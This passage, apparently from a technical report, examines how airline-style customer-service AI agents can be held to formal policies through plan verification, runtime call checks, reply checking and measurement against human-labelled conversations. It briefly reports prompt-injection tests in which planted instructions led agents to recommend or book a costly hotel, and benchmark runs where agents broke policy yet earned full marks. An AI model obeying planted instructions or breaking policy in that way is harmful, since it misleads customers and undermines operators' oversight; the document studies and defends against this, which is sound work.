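A checker that examines one call at a time may detect a problem too late. Suppose a customer wants to exchange one booking for another. The checker correctly approves the cancellation of the old booking, then correctly blocks the new one because it breaks a different rule, leaving the customer with no booking.

*Soteria* reduces this risk by having the agent write a complete plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a graph of stages connected by tool calls, with a condition on each branch. In a worked example, the policy requires the agent to check for flown legs before cancelling and allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking. The agent proposes this plan:

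1. Look up the booking.
2. Calculate the hours since the customer made it.
3. Cancel if the result is at most 24, and otherwise refuse.

Dafny, a program that proves properties of other programs, then examines every path through the plan. On the path to the cancellation, it proves that the booking exists and is recent enough. But no step on that path checks whether any leg has already been flown, so the proof fails and the planner has to repair the plan. Dafny also verifies that each call meets its tool's requirements and that the plan never reaches a stage with no possible next step.

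The agent may depart from a verified plan, and the planner does not always produce a plan that passes every check. *Soteria* therefore also checks each call at runtime. When it blocks a call, the agent can see from the plan which steps remain open.

On 207 tasks from three benchmarks, *Soteria* raised the success rate by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points over the best alternative, depending on the model and benchmark. All of its runs conformed to the formal specifications, compared with at most 93% of the alternatives' runs. As in Hong and colleagues' study, a monitor that blocks every forbidden call should produce full conformance. Conformance also depends on the specifications, which a model generated and the researchers corrected by hand.

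Planning ahead probably suits a refund with fixed steps better than a conversation in which the customer keeps changing her request, because each change can force the agent to write and verify a new plan.

### Checking what the agent tells the customer

A check on tool calls does not stop the agent from misinforming the customer, as Air Canada's chatbot did. Palumbo and colleagues found this gap when they tested FORGE against instructions planted in documents, emails and web pages. In their most secure set-ups, 10 to 12 of 4,745 attacks succeeded, depending on the rules. All of these attacks got the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its final answer, which FORGE did not check.

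To check replies, the airline has to hold back each draft until the check finishes, so the customer cannot read the text as the model writes it. The checker has to identify the claims in the draft. Automated Reasoning checks, part of Amazon's Bedrock platform, do this for claims about a policy. Winston and colleagues used Bedrock's translation tool for their rules.

Once the airline's policy exists as declared variables and formal rules, language models translate the customer's question and the agent's draft into premises, which are the facts assumed, and claims, which are the statements to test. A solver then determines whether the rules and premises prove the claim, contradict it or leave it open. According to Amazon's documentation, the service can return seven verdicts. The examples below assume that the airline has encoded rules 2 and 3 correctly:

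| Verdict | Meaning | Example of a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises prove the claim | "You have an unflown business booking, so you can cancel." |
| Invalid | The rules and premises contradict the claim | "You have flown the first leg, but you can still cancel." |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | "You booked 30 hours ago, so you can cancel." |
| Impossible | The premises contradict each other or the rules | "You booked a week ago, less than 24 hours ago." |
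| Translation ambiguous | The models' translations disagree | "That should be fine." |
| Too complex | The text exceeds what the service can process in time | A long answer about many bookings |
| No translations | Nothing relevant matches the declared variables | "Have a pleasant journey." |

The service reports a verdict on the draft but does not block it. The airline's software has to decide whether to send the draft, have the agent rewrite it or ask the customer for a missing fact. After a few failed drafts, the software could send a fixed message or transfer the conversation to a person.

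When Amazon made the feature generally available in August 2025, it advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy", its own best-case figure. How well the checks work for an airline also depends on its rules. Suppose a draft tells a customer with no grounds for cancelling that she can cancel a 30-hour-old booking. With the underconstrained rule that Winston and colleagues obtained from Bedrock, the check would return "satisfiable" instead of "invalid", and software that withheld only invalid drafts would send the draft.

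Even a "valid" result covers only the parts of a text that the service has translated. If a draft says that a forged medical certificate entitles the customer to cancel, and the vocabulary has no variable for forgery, the service can still find the claim valid.

Some replies need other checks. The sentence "I have cancelled your booking" describes an event, so code can look for a successful cancellation in the trace. The question "Would you like a 100-dollar voucher?" breaks rule 5 if the customer has not asked for compensation, even though it states nothing false. The check `offers_compensation(m)` is meant to detect such offers.

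### Prevented violations and wrongly blocked requests

A check is only useful if the violations it prevents matter more than the legitimate requests it blocks. Reddy and colleagues compared each call that their checks had blocked with the benchmark's reference solution. A block was correct if the reference solution also avoided the call, and wrong if it made the call. They included a fifth check, on basic economy bookings, which they had left out of the main experiment:

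| Check | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility for cancellation | 161 | 0 |
| Record read before a change | 70 | 20 |
| Basic economy restrictions | 15 | 3 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 0 |
| Baggage allowance | 2 | 40 |

The baggage check was as deterministic as the cancellation check, but it was consistently wrong, blocking 20 legitimate calls for every violation it prevented. When the researchers removed one check at a time, task success fell only when they removed the cancellation check. It rose when they removed any of the others, even the passenger check, which had blocked no legitimate calls. Preventing a violation evidently does not always help the agent finish the task.

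The harm done by a wrong block depends on whether the agent can recover from it. If a check wrongly requires the agent to read a record first, the agent can usually read it and try again, but if a check uses the wrong baggage allowance, every further attempt fails too. In a retail test where the tools already enforced many of the rules, a programming mistake in the extra checks blocked corrected calls that the tools would have accepted. Success fell from 40 to 37 of 64 trials, a difference that could be due to chance.

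More precise facts can reduce the cost. When Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE against planted instructions, they compared two rule sets. One blocked consequential actions once the agent had read any untrusted text. The other traced an action's targets back to the user's request or to trusted records. Both were used with a GPT-4o agent whose prompt repeated the user's request after each set of tool results:

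| Rules | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Block after any untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Trace the action's targets | 0.9% | 62.5% |

Tracing the targets let the agent complete nearly twice as many ordinary tasks with about the same protection, but it still completed about a quarter fewer than without rules. A bank might accept that loss for payments, but an airline probably would not for baggage changes.

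The airline benchmark also makes blocking look better than it would be in ordinary service, because 24 of its 50 tasks call for a refusal. Suppose, for illustration, that a check stops 95% of forbidden cancellations and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate ones. If half of 1,000 requests are forbidden, it prevents 475 violations and wrongly blocks 10 customers. If only 20 are forbidden, it prevents 19 violations and wrongly blocks about 20 customers. In the second case, the check is worthwhile only if allowing a forbidden cancellation harms the airline more than refusing a legitimate one.

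The airline can estimate these numbers before it blocks any calls. Hong and colleagues counted violations by unprotected agents by running their checks in a mode that recorded each forbidden call without stopping it. The airline could do the same with its existing agent or staff for a few weeks and have people read the calls the checker would have blocked. It could then enforce the accurate rules, correct the others and send doubtful cases to a person.

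## Measuring coverage on labelled conversations

Reading the calls a checker would have blocked shows its false alarms, but not the violations it misses. To find those, the airline needs conversations in which people have marked every violation without looking at the formal rules. It can then run the rules over the same conversations and compare the results with those labels.

### Case coverage, violation recall and precision

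The unit of measurement is the decision point, a moment at which the company's norms determine whether the agent acted properly. Most decision points are tool calls or messages. Others are omissions, such as an agent's failure to explain a refusal, which a checker that tests only proposed actions never examines. Three figures compare the schema with the labels:

case coverage = decision points with an applicable rule / all decision points

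violation recall = marked violations that the schema flags / all marked violations

precision = flags that match a marked violation / all flags

A rule counts as applicable here only if it formalises the norm that decides the case. Otherwise, broad rules could inflate the coverage figure. For example, Rule 4 requires confirmation for every change to a booking, so every baggage change would count as covered even if the schema had no rule about baggage.

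Clause coverage, the share of written requirements with a formal counterpart, does not account for how often each requirement applies. Suppose the airline formalises every rule in the example except rule 4. Clause coverage is 80%, but if half of all decision points depend on confirmation, case coverage is at most 50%. The two figures can also differ because of unwritten norms. If staff never move a child to a different flight from the parents but no clause forbids it, even a complete translation of the policy leaves those cases uncovered.

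### Sampling and labelling

The airline should draw whole conversations at random from a period after the rules were finished. If violations are rare, it may also want extra conversations from complaints or refunds, but it must then weight the results to match ordinary traffic. A sample of bad outcomes alone can't show how often agents break the rules. *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch*, a Danish audit, links 13 of 18 potentially preventable deaths to dispatchers not complying with their protocol. That figure doesn't measure how often dispatchers depart from the protocol in calls that end well. A Norwegian study cited in the audit looked at adherence more generally and found that call-takers followed their protocol in 75% of calls on average.

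Annotators receive the conversation, the tool results and the written policy, but not the formal rules or their verdicts. If they saw the rules, they would probably overlook violations that the rules don't cover. For each decision point, they record the norm that decides the case, whether the agent broke it, and the facts behind their judgement, such as "the customer agreed in message 14". They may name a norm that is not in the policy.

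At least two people should label the same conversations independently. Suppose that each marks 60 violations among 400 decision points and that 48 of these are the same. They agree on 376 points, or 94%, but mostly on points where nothing went wrong. Two people who each marked 15% of the points at random would agree 74.5% of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (0.94 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.76

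Each annotator found only 80% of the other's violations. A schema that reproduced one annotator's judgements perfectly would have a recall of 80% against the other's labels, so it would make little sense to expect 95%. Where the two disagree, a third person can decide the final label. The airline should also keep both annotators' original labels, because repeated conflicts may mean that people disagree about the norm itself.

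The style of a policy also affects how reliably people can label whether a conversation complies with it. Norwegian emergency operators work with criteria-based guidelines, which give them more freedom in talking to callers than a fixed algorithm would. *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval* notes that critics object to such guidelines because it is hard to tell whether an operator followed them.

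### Replaying the traces

In a replay, a program steps through each recorded conversation and applies the schema to get a verdict at every decision point, using only what was known at that moment. The log must contain the tool results as the agent received them, because the underlying records can change. For example, the record of a booking that was unflown when the agent cancelled another leg of the trip may be different a week later.

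*CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in regulated customer service, illustrates what to log. Its append-only log numbers every message, tool call, result, confirmation and submission, so a finding can point to a specific event. The log distinguishes calls the agent requested from submissions the surrounding software made. It also keeps blocked attempts, which are evidence that the agent tried to bypass the proper route. Because the log includes both the confirmation and the submission, a program can test whether the submitted fields match the ones the customer confirmed.

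A benchmark run can break a policy rule and still earn full marks, so scores cannot replace labelled violations. Palumbo and colleagues checked 1,368 retail runs from τ²-bench, made without their checker, for breaches of two rules that the benchmark does not score directly. In 17 runs, the agent looked up product information before authenticating the customer, and 13 of those runs earned full marks. In another three, the agent modified an order's items and then changed its address in a later turn, which the policy forbids, and all three earned full marks.

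After the replay, somebody sorts every mismatch by cause. A missed violation usually has one of three:

- The schema has no rule for the norm.
- The program got a fact wrong, such as whether the customer agreed.
- The schema has a rule for the norm, but the rule gives the wrong answer.

To help separate these causes, a second replay has the program use the facts that the annotators recorded instead of extracting its own. If the mismatch disappears, the cause was an extraction error. If it remains, the reviewer looks for a rule that formalises the norm, to determine whether the rule is faulty or missing.

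*INSURE-Dial* (2026) applies the same idea to phone calls divided into phases. To test whether a model can judge compliance, the benchmark gives the model the correct phase boundaries, so errors in finding a phase do not count as errors in judging compliance. It also separates whether somebody gave the required information from whether the other party had asked for it first. If a speaker volunteers the information, the call meets the information requirement but not the procedural one.

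Palumbo and colleagues report a clear case of a missing rule. In one of their tests, the agent encountered a planted instruction to reserve the most expensive hotel in Paris. The user had set a price limit, but no rule checked the price. Three such bookings went through because the dates matched the user's request and the hotel was in a trusted catalogue.

Some mismatches are annotation errors. Reviewers should not know which verdict came from the schema, or they may change labels to agree with the rules the labels are meant to test.

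### A worked example

Suppose the airline labels 400 decision points, and the annotators agree on a final list of 60 violations. The replay gives these invented results:

| Schema's result | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable rule, flagged | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Applicable rule, not flagged | 7 | 268 | 275 |
| No applicable rule | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 340 | 400 |

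Case coverage is 340 of 400, or 85%. Violation recall is 45 of 60, or 75%. Precision is 69%, since 20 of the 65 flags are false alarms.

Of the 15 missed violations, 8 had no rule, 4 had an extraction error and 3 had a wrong rule. Writing the missing rules would help most, raising recall to as much as 53 of 60, or 88%. Fixing only the extraction errors would raise it to 82%, and fixing only the wrong rules would raise it to 80%. The airline needs new conversations to confirm any improvement, because rules repaired to fit this sample will do well on it.

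The table treats a point without a rule as unflagged. If the airline denied by default and every default refusal counted as a flag, recall would also rise to 88%, but precision would fall to 53 of 125, or 42%. Default decisions should be counted separately because this rise in recall would not mean that the schema contained any more of the airline's norms.

**Uncertainty.** Sixty violations are a small sample. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true recall. With an observed share p, a sample of n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

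(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.75 and n = 60, this becomes (0.782 ± 0.114) / 1.064, or about 63% to 84%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar range here but fails when a checker gets everything right. If a checker flagged 10 of 10 violations, the simpler formula would give 100% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval would run from 72% to 100%.

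Both formulas assume that the violations are independent, but an agent that misunderstands a booking may break the same rule three times in one conversation. Sixty violations from 20 conversations therefore contain less information than 60 violations from 60 conversations. The airline can allow for this by repeatedly redrawing whole conversations from its sample and recalculating recall each time, which usually gives a wider range than the formulas do.

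As with wrongly blocked cancellations, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags when violations are rare. In the example, violations make up 15% of the decision points and precision is 69%. If violations made up 2% in daily service and the error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 21%.

**Norms the sample missed.** The airline also wants to know how often a future conversation will involve a norm that none of the 400 points did. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of norms that occurred exactly once. If there are 12, the estimate is

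12 / 400 = 3%

If we remove one of the 400 decision points at random, its norm will be missing from the other 399 only if the point was one of the 12, which happens 3% of the time. The next new point is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so the chance that its norm is missing from the sample is also about 3%.

A norm that is new to the sample may still have a rule in the schema, because the authors worked from the written policy, so the 3% should not be added to the 15% of points without a rule. The 3% also depends on how finely the annotators divide norms, since splitting a norm into narrower ones tends to produce more that occur only once. Finally, the estimate relies on future conversations resembling past ones, so it would be of little use during a pilots' strike.

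### What labelled conversations exist

Four public datasets have labels that could support such a test, but none contains conversations with real customers. People role-played the conversations in ABCD and STAR, and language models wrote or helped write those in DynaBench and SafePyramid.

*Action-Based Conversations Dataset* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents ABCD, a set of 10,042 chats between crowd workers playing customers and support agents of an online shop. The agents followed a written manual and had to pass a 20-question quiz on the task, which only 20% of applicants did. Customers received a short prompt describing their problem but not how to solve it. Because the researchers had assigned each problem, they could automatically look up which actions the manual required. A program can compare the required actions with what the agent did and find steps that are missing or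 out of order.

This is the closest match to the airline's situation, with one written policy and thousands of conversations under it. However, the labels are based on the assigned problem, not on what the customer said. Chen and colleagues also discarded chats with too few actions, which probably removed some of the violations that a coverage test needs.

Anyone reusing ABCD also has to decide how strictly to score its conversations. *TRACER* (2026), a study of early failure detection, counts a conversation as successful if the agent completes at least 80% of the required actions in order. This threshold allows for chats that end early, but an agent that skipped the identity check in a five-step procedure would also pass.

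In *STAR*, Mosig, Mehri and Kober (2020) paired crowd workers as users and "wizards", who played the automated system. The dataset's 5,820 dialogues cover 24 tasks, each with a flow chart for the wizard. To make the users less predictable, the researchers sent them instructions during the conversation, such as to change their minds or tell a joke. Wizards asked their opening questions in the expected order in 91% of single-task dialogues, with skipped and repeated questions allowed. When a user began by giving the second piece of information on the chart, wizards often asked for the third instead of the first. A checker could look for such lapses, but the charts mostly describe how to complete a task, so the dataset provides little information about prohibitions. The researchers also did not label what users meant, which makes the wizards' later choices difficult to judge.

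DynaBench tests models that screen conversations for breaches of a given policy. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) had smaller language models write the training dialogues and GPT-4o label each one against a single rule at a time. Three people then checked 743 of the harder examples, and their labels agreed strongly with the dataset's (kappa of 0.85) on whether a dialogue broke any rule. Matching labels could still rest on different rules, which would matter when measuring recall for each rule. The separate test set has 543 dialogues, which models helped write from handwritten descriptions of what the agent does wrong or right.

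*SafePyramid* has more detailed labels, which list every rule the chatbot broke in each of its 1,000 conversations. Domain experts reviewed the material in two rounds. Some rules are distractors, which concern the same topic but do not apply to what happened. A schema that applies a distractor has matched the topic instead of the conduct. Other rules are exceptions that cancel a violation, or conditions that create one. The task is hard for language models. GPT-5.5 named exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, and in 35.3% when they interacted.

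| Set | Conversations | Origin | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 10,042 | Role-played | Actions that the manual requires |
| STAR | 5,820 | Role-played | The wizard's actions, with a flow chart for each task |
| DynaBench | 543 for testing | Simulated, with human-written outlines | Whether the agent broke the policy, and how |
| SafePyramid | 1,000 | Simulated, with expert review | Every rule that the chatbot broke |

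### Thin evidence for each rule

A large dataset can contain very little evidence about any one rule. In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) wanted to train a separate classifier for each of several rules and looked for test data in DynaBench. They required each rule to have at least 20 labelled dialogues, including at least one violation, and only two of the 278 rules in the test set qualified.

One rule tells the agent to send a specific message if the user repeats or rephrases the same message three times, and the other forbids disclosing employees' GPS coordinates. The first had 34 test cases and the second had 22. Mazza and Levi added human-annotated examples to bring the totals to 158 and 112. With only 22 cases, a checker's recall would have been very uncertain. If half of the cases were violations and the checker flagged all 11, the Wilson interval for its recall would still extend down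 to 74%.

The same problem is worse in SafePyramid. It has 61,699 distinct rules spread over 1,000 conversations, so most rules probably appear with only one conversation. Such a dataset can be used to measure how well a model applies unfamiliar rules in general, but the airline needs to know whether its own cancellation rule works.

Labelled violations can also be too similar to each other. Another test set that Mazza and Levi adapted contained 112 faulty plans written by an AI assistant, all with the same fault, a missing closing tag. A checker that looked only for the tag would have had perfect recall. Mazza and Levi restored the tags, then had a person introduce different faults.

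Generating more conversations with a model would be the simplest remedy, but it may make the test too easy. Mazza and Levi tested ten models on human-curated and synthetic examples. All ten did better on the synthetic examples for the privacy rule and for a set about health advice. GPT-5-mini scored 73% on the human-curated health examples and 94% on the synthetic ones. The difference was not consistent across all their tasks, and people had verified the synthetic labels. Still, an airline that tested only on generated conversations could easily overestimate how well its checker works.

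### The lack of tests on real customers

A search found no studies that apply a formalised company policy to real customer conversations and report how many human-marked violations it catches. Privacy is one likely reason, since the transcripts contain names, bookings and complaints.

Research on call centres uses parts of the method. *A combined approach to the analysis of speech conversations* (2022) says that supervisors usually check quality by listening to a random selection of calls. It proposes transcribing the calls, tagging them with keywords and then analysing the tags logically, with the agents' data anonymised. *Text-Based Detection of On-Hold Scripts in Contact Center Calls* (2024) describes how to check a script rule using two independent sources: a classifier that finds phrases announcing a hold, and the phone system's record of when each hold began. An agent breaks the script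 by placing a client on hold without announcing it. If the agent announces a hold that the system doesn't record, this suggests that the client was made to wait without the hold being registered.

*LogiDebrief* (2025) is closer in its formal language. It expresses call-takers' duties in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic with time intervals. A language model reads the transcript and answers yes or no to questions such as whether the call-taker performed a particular action. The formula then requires that the action occurred at some time during the call. A yes does not show when the action occurred, so it alone could not prove that a customer had agreed before a cancellation.

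For now, an airline has to label its own conversations. Supervisors who review calls already make many of the necessary judgements, but they would have to record them for each decision point.

### Agreement with a model judge

Labelling by hand is slow. Palumbo and colleagues tried using a language model for the labelling when they had a model translate the airline policy into Datalog for FORGE. They recorded conversations in which nothing was blocked and found each point where FORGE would have had to decide whether to block a call. A model judge then read the written policy and the conversation up to that point, and labelled the proposed call. The translating program revised its rules until they matched the judge's labels at every point, except where it could attribute a disagreement to a labelling error.

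They ran the whole procedure five times, with conversations from ten airline tasks. All five rule sets ended in full agreement with the judge. The researchers then enforced each on three other tasks, with five trials per task:

| Rule set | Successful trials out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Translation 1 | 14 |
| Translation 2 | 15 |
| Translation 3 | 15 |
| Translation 4 | 13 |
| Translation 5 | 10 |
| Written by hand | 15 |

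Five more translations from an earlier version of the program also agreed fully with the judge. The worst of the ten succeeded in only 8 of 15 trials.

Seven of the eight failures in the table came from one task, in which the rules blocked a legitimate cancellation. Some translated rules required every customer to give a covered reason, although the policy requires one only when the customer relies on insurance. Others required the customer's latest message to contain the confirmation. The recorded conversations could not reveal these mistakes because they contained three proposed cancellations, all of which the judge had labelled as violations. A rule that banned every cancellation would have matched these labels just as well.

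The sample could measure recall for cancellations but not false alarms, because it contained no permitted cancellations that could be wrongly flagged. The airline should therefore check that its sample contains both permitted and forbidden cases for each important rule, and add any that are missing.

The failed task also shows why mismatches can be hard to sort. The program that identified cancellation reasons did not recognise the customer's wording, which is an extraction error. The handwritten rules had the same weakness but still allowed the cancellation, because they treated a covered reason as only one of several grounds. The customer was blocked only because the program misread the reason and the rule was also wrong.

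Agreement with this judge is weaker evidence than agreement with people for two further reasons. The translator and the judge used the same underlying model, so they could make the same error in interpreting a clause and give the same wrong answer. The program also kept revising the rules until they matched the judge's labels, so full agreement was the condition for stopping, not an independent result. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge the shared model and the lack of a human standard. Using a judge from another company and testing on new conversations would be an improvement, but the airline would still have to label a sample by hand to find out how often that judge was wrong.

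### Conformance checking

Business analysts have long compared recorded behaviour with written procedures. This is called conformance checking in process mining, the analysis of event records from business systems. It needs an event log, with one trace for each run of the process, and a model of how the process should go. In *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026), a trace conforms if it contains every required operation and no forbidden one.

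*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) divides the techniques into three main groups. Rule-based methods test each trace against separate constraints, much as the airline's checker does. Token replay moves markers through a diagram of the process as events occur and detects steps that happen before the diagram allows them. Alignment looks for the smallest set of insertions and deletions that would turn the trace into a permitted one.

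Suppose the airline's procedure for cancelling has five steps: verify the customer, look up the booking, list the details, get a yes and cancel. An agent verifies, looks up and cancels. The best alignment inserts the two missing steps, at a cost of 2. The most expensive alignment would delete all three recorded steps and insert all five required ones, at a cost of 8. A common measure of trace fitness, the degree to which a trace conforms, is then

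1 − 2/8 = 75%

The agent cancelled a booking without the customer's consent and still scored 75%. Averaging scores over a log can hide such a violation completely, so the list of deviations is more useful to the airline than the score. Unlike a "violation" flag, an alignment shows where the trace departed from the procedure.

*Reviewing Uses of Regulatory Compliance Monitoring* (2025) describes conformance checking as suitable for monitoring compliance with regulations. The method relies on a model that correctly states what should happen. If many traces deviate, agents may be breaking the rules, or the rules may be wrong. Violation recall and precision must be measured against human labels because the schema itself is being tested. Conversations are also less orderly than most business processes, so a model with a fixed sequence would report many harmless deviations. Separate constraints,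 such as "a yes must precede the cancellation", suit conversations better.

### Mining rules from conversations

If human agents have handled thousands of cancellations, their conversations should contain information about the rules they follow. *Unsupervised Extraction of Dialogue Policies from Conversations* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2024) presents a method for extracting typical flows from such records. The paper uses "dialogue policy" to mean a usual course of conversation, not a set of rules about what an agent may do.

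A language model first labels each turn with a short standard phrase, such as "user provides account number". A program then groups phrases with similar meanings and combines all the conversations about one task into a graph. Each phrase is a node, and each arrow is weighted by how many times one phrase followed another. The program then looks for the path from the usual opening to the usual ending that has the highest minimum arrow weight.

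Suppose one path has arrows with weights of 90, 80 and 60, and another has weights of 120, 110 and 20. The program chooses the first because its lowest weight is 60, compared with 20 for the second. The second has a higher total, but few conversations made one of its transitions. Since the arrows can come from different conversations, no single conversation may have followed the chosen path from start to finish. The program also looks for digressions, such as the exchange that follows when a customer has forgotten the account number.

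Sreedhar and colleagues tested the method on ABCD and on a second dataset whose dialogues came from machine-generated outlines. They compared the extracted flows with the conversations and found that the graph worked better than simply asking a language model for a flow. A script or program had shaped the conversations in both datasets, so they had a regular pattern to recover. Ordinary customer service conversations may be less consistent.

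A frequent pattern is not necessarily a norm. If most agents skip the confirmation because they are busy, the extracted flow will skip it too. Prohibitions are even harder to infer from the records. Agents who obey rule 3 never cancel a flown booking, but the records also lack many actions that nobody has forbidden and no customer has requested. Refusals are better evidence of a prohibition, especially if the agent gives a reason.

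Researchers have tried similar mining for access control. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025) tested whether language models can infer rules that depend on the attributes of users and resources. It concludes that the models perform too erratically to do this unsupervised in large systems, and suggests combining them with established mining algorithms.

Mining is therefore more useful for finding questions than for writing rules. If agents look up the weather before nearly every refund and no clause mentions it, a reviewer can ask why. The agents may be following an unwritten norm that belongs in the schema, or a habit left over from an old computer system. The airline can then check a candidate rule against the labelled decision points before adopting it.

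## Handling what the rules leave out

A rule set can do well on labelled conversations and still produce no answer, or a bad one, when a customer asks for something its writers never considered. Careful drafting makes such gaps rarer but cannot rule them out, for reasons that legal philosophers and economists had already worked out.

### Words with unclear edges

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart calls the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. A dispute in the penumbra is about whether the facts fit the rule's terms. Logic cannot settle that, so somebody has to decide and take responsibility for the consequences.

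Rule 3 of the airline example, which bans cancelling once the passenger has flown any leg, also has borderline cases. Suppose a passenger's plane takes off, develops a fault and lands back at the same airport an hour later. If she then wants to cancel, it is unclear whether she has flown a leg. Writing the rule as `legs_flown > 0` makes the comparison exact but doesn't remove the ambiguity, because whoever wrote the code that counts legs has already decided whether this flight counts, perhaps without noticing.

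In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart describes general rules as having an "open texture" and traces this to two human limitations. Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not settled what they want in the cases they fail to foresee. Somebody who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet has decided that quiet matters more than cars, but not whether it matters more than letting children play with electric toy cars. Similarly, the airline may want rule 3 to stop passengers from using half a trip and getting a refund for all of it, or it may want to avoid handling tickets once a passenger has boarded. It had no need to choose between these aims until a plane turned back.

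Further definitions reduce the uncertainty but cannot remove it, because they also contain general terms. If the airline defines a flown leg as one that "reached its destination", it then has to decide whether a flight that landed at another airport 80 kilometres away counts.

A clearly worded rule can also give a doubtful answer. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) discusses Lon Fuller's reply to Hart, which used the example of a working military truck that stands in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller argued that nobody could know whether this rule covered it without considering the rule's purpose. The equivalent for the airline is a passenger whose return flight it cancels after she has flown out. Rule 3 clearly covers her, whether or not it should, so a checker would record an ordinary refusal without marking it as doubtful.

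### Exceptions without end

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a seemingly complete contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. The contract omits exceptions the parties would want, such as excusing delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten. If they added both, they could still think of others, such as a strike, a closed road or a warehouse fire. The list of conditions that a general rule depends on has no natural end, which John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called the qualification problem.

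Rule 4 accepts an explicit yes to the listed details. Suppose a customer answers yes and a minute later writes that her young son typed it. The airline can add "unless somebody else typed the answer", but that exception would not cover a customer who says yes while thinking of a different trip, or one who says yes because a fraudster on the phone is telling her what to type.

A checker can assume that no exception applies unless the facts show one. Rules with "unless" clauses work this way. The airline then doesn't have to rule out every strange possibility before each cancellation, but the checker will still miss any exception that nobody has added to the list.

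### Gaps left on purpose

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what follows from every action in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield review why real contracts are incomplete. The parties cannot think of everything, and working out and drafting more terms costs money. A court may also be unable to verify a fact that the contract depends on, just as the airline cannot tell from a chat whether a customer is ill. But parties sometimes leave a term open deliberately, because they expect to know more later and can then renegotiate or let a court fill the gap. An airline could reasonably wait for a volcanic eruption before deciding its refund rules for ash clouds.

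A human worker still faces limits where her contract has gaps. In one of the paper's examples, an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room. When a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, although the contract does not mention vases, because she knows that if she broke it she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase.

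Suppose a mother asks the airline's agent to cancel her own ticket, and the agent can see that her six-year-old has a separate booking on the same flight. The five rules allow the cancellation if she meets their conditions, but a human clerk would ask who will travel with the child.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need to predict what a community would condemn. They doubt that anyone could build in the norms themselves, because norms vary so much with context. For example, nobody minds about the broken vase if the boxes contain equipment that injured patients urgently need. They offer prediction as a conjecture and a research programme, and do not present a system that does it. Current language models would often ask about the child, but nothing guarantees it.

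### Norms on which people disagree

The two conflicting CRMArena-Pro requests that Hong and colleagues found differ only in their opening words. The labels require the agent to refuse "Considering recent discussions, should this lead be considered qualified?" but to answer the same question when it begins "After assessing recent discussions". A rule based on the wording could satisfy both labels only by treating "considering" differently from "after assessing", which no company would want.

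This pair could be a labelling mistake, but Hong and colleagues also found benchmarks based on different principles. MobileSafetyBench requires an agent to ask the user's permission every time before it shares private information. Under MPCI, the agent should share confidential information in suitable social settings and refuse in others, but it gets no instructions on which settings are suitable. LPS-Bench classes an agent as unsafe if it follows instructions rigidly and ignores what the user meant. Hong and colleagues dispute this, because with medical records it may be safer to do exactly what the instruction says.

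An airline would face such disagreements too. A man who paid for his wife's ticket asks whether she is still booked on Friday's flight. One employee would tell him because he paid, and another would refuse because she is the passenger. More examples would not settle this, since the employees agree on the facts. Someone with the authority has to pick one answer, and writing a formal rule at least exposes the disagreement.

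### Whether incompleteness defeats formal policies

A checker enforces only the norms that somebody has written down, and nobody can write down every norm, so an agent can pass every check and still behave badly. The checks are still useful, because a checker that blocks every cancellation of a flown booking will do so whether or not the airline has thought about ash clouds. A policy in a prompt has the same gaps, but a person or a language model can try to fill them with common sense, which a formal checker cannot do. The airline therefore needs something in addition to the checker.

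Hong and colleagues reply that developers can list the important rules if an agent has only a few tools. Hart's chapter supports the principle, because Hart accepts that rules could settle every case beforehand if the world had a finite number of features and we knew all the ways they could combine. But Hart points out that we do not live in such a world.

A checker decides cases using only the facts in its vocabulary. The cancellation condition depends on seven true-or-false facts, which are whether the customer is verified, has confirmed and has flown a leg, and whether each of the four grounds holds. Of the 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, the rules allow cancellation in 15 and refuse it in the other 113, so every combination is covered. But two very different customers can have the same seven values. If the software counts any departure as a flown leg, it treats a passenger whose plane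 turned back the same as one who flew to Rome and stayed for a week.

The reply is strongest for actions, because the list of tools is finite. It is weaker for the circumstances of an action, and weakest for messages, because `send(m)` is a single action with unlimited possible contents.

Hart's chapter also offers a way to choose which norms to formalise. A general rule against killing works because very few circumstances change our view of killing, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are easy to state. The right precautions against accidental injury vary too much for such a rule, so the law requires "reasonable care" and lets courts decide what that meant in each case. By this test, the ban on cancelling flown bookings is a good candidate for a formal rule, but a duty to treat bereaved customers considerately is not.

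### The British Nationality Act as a program

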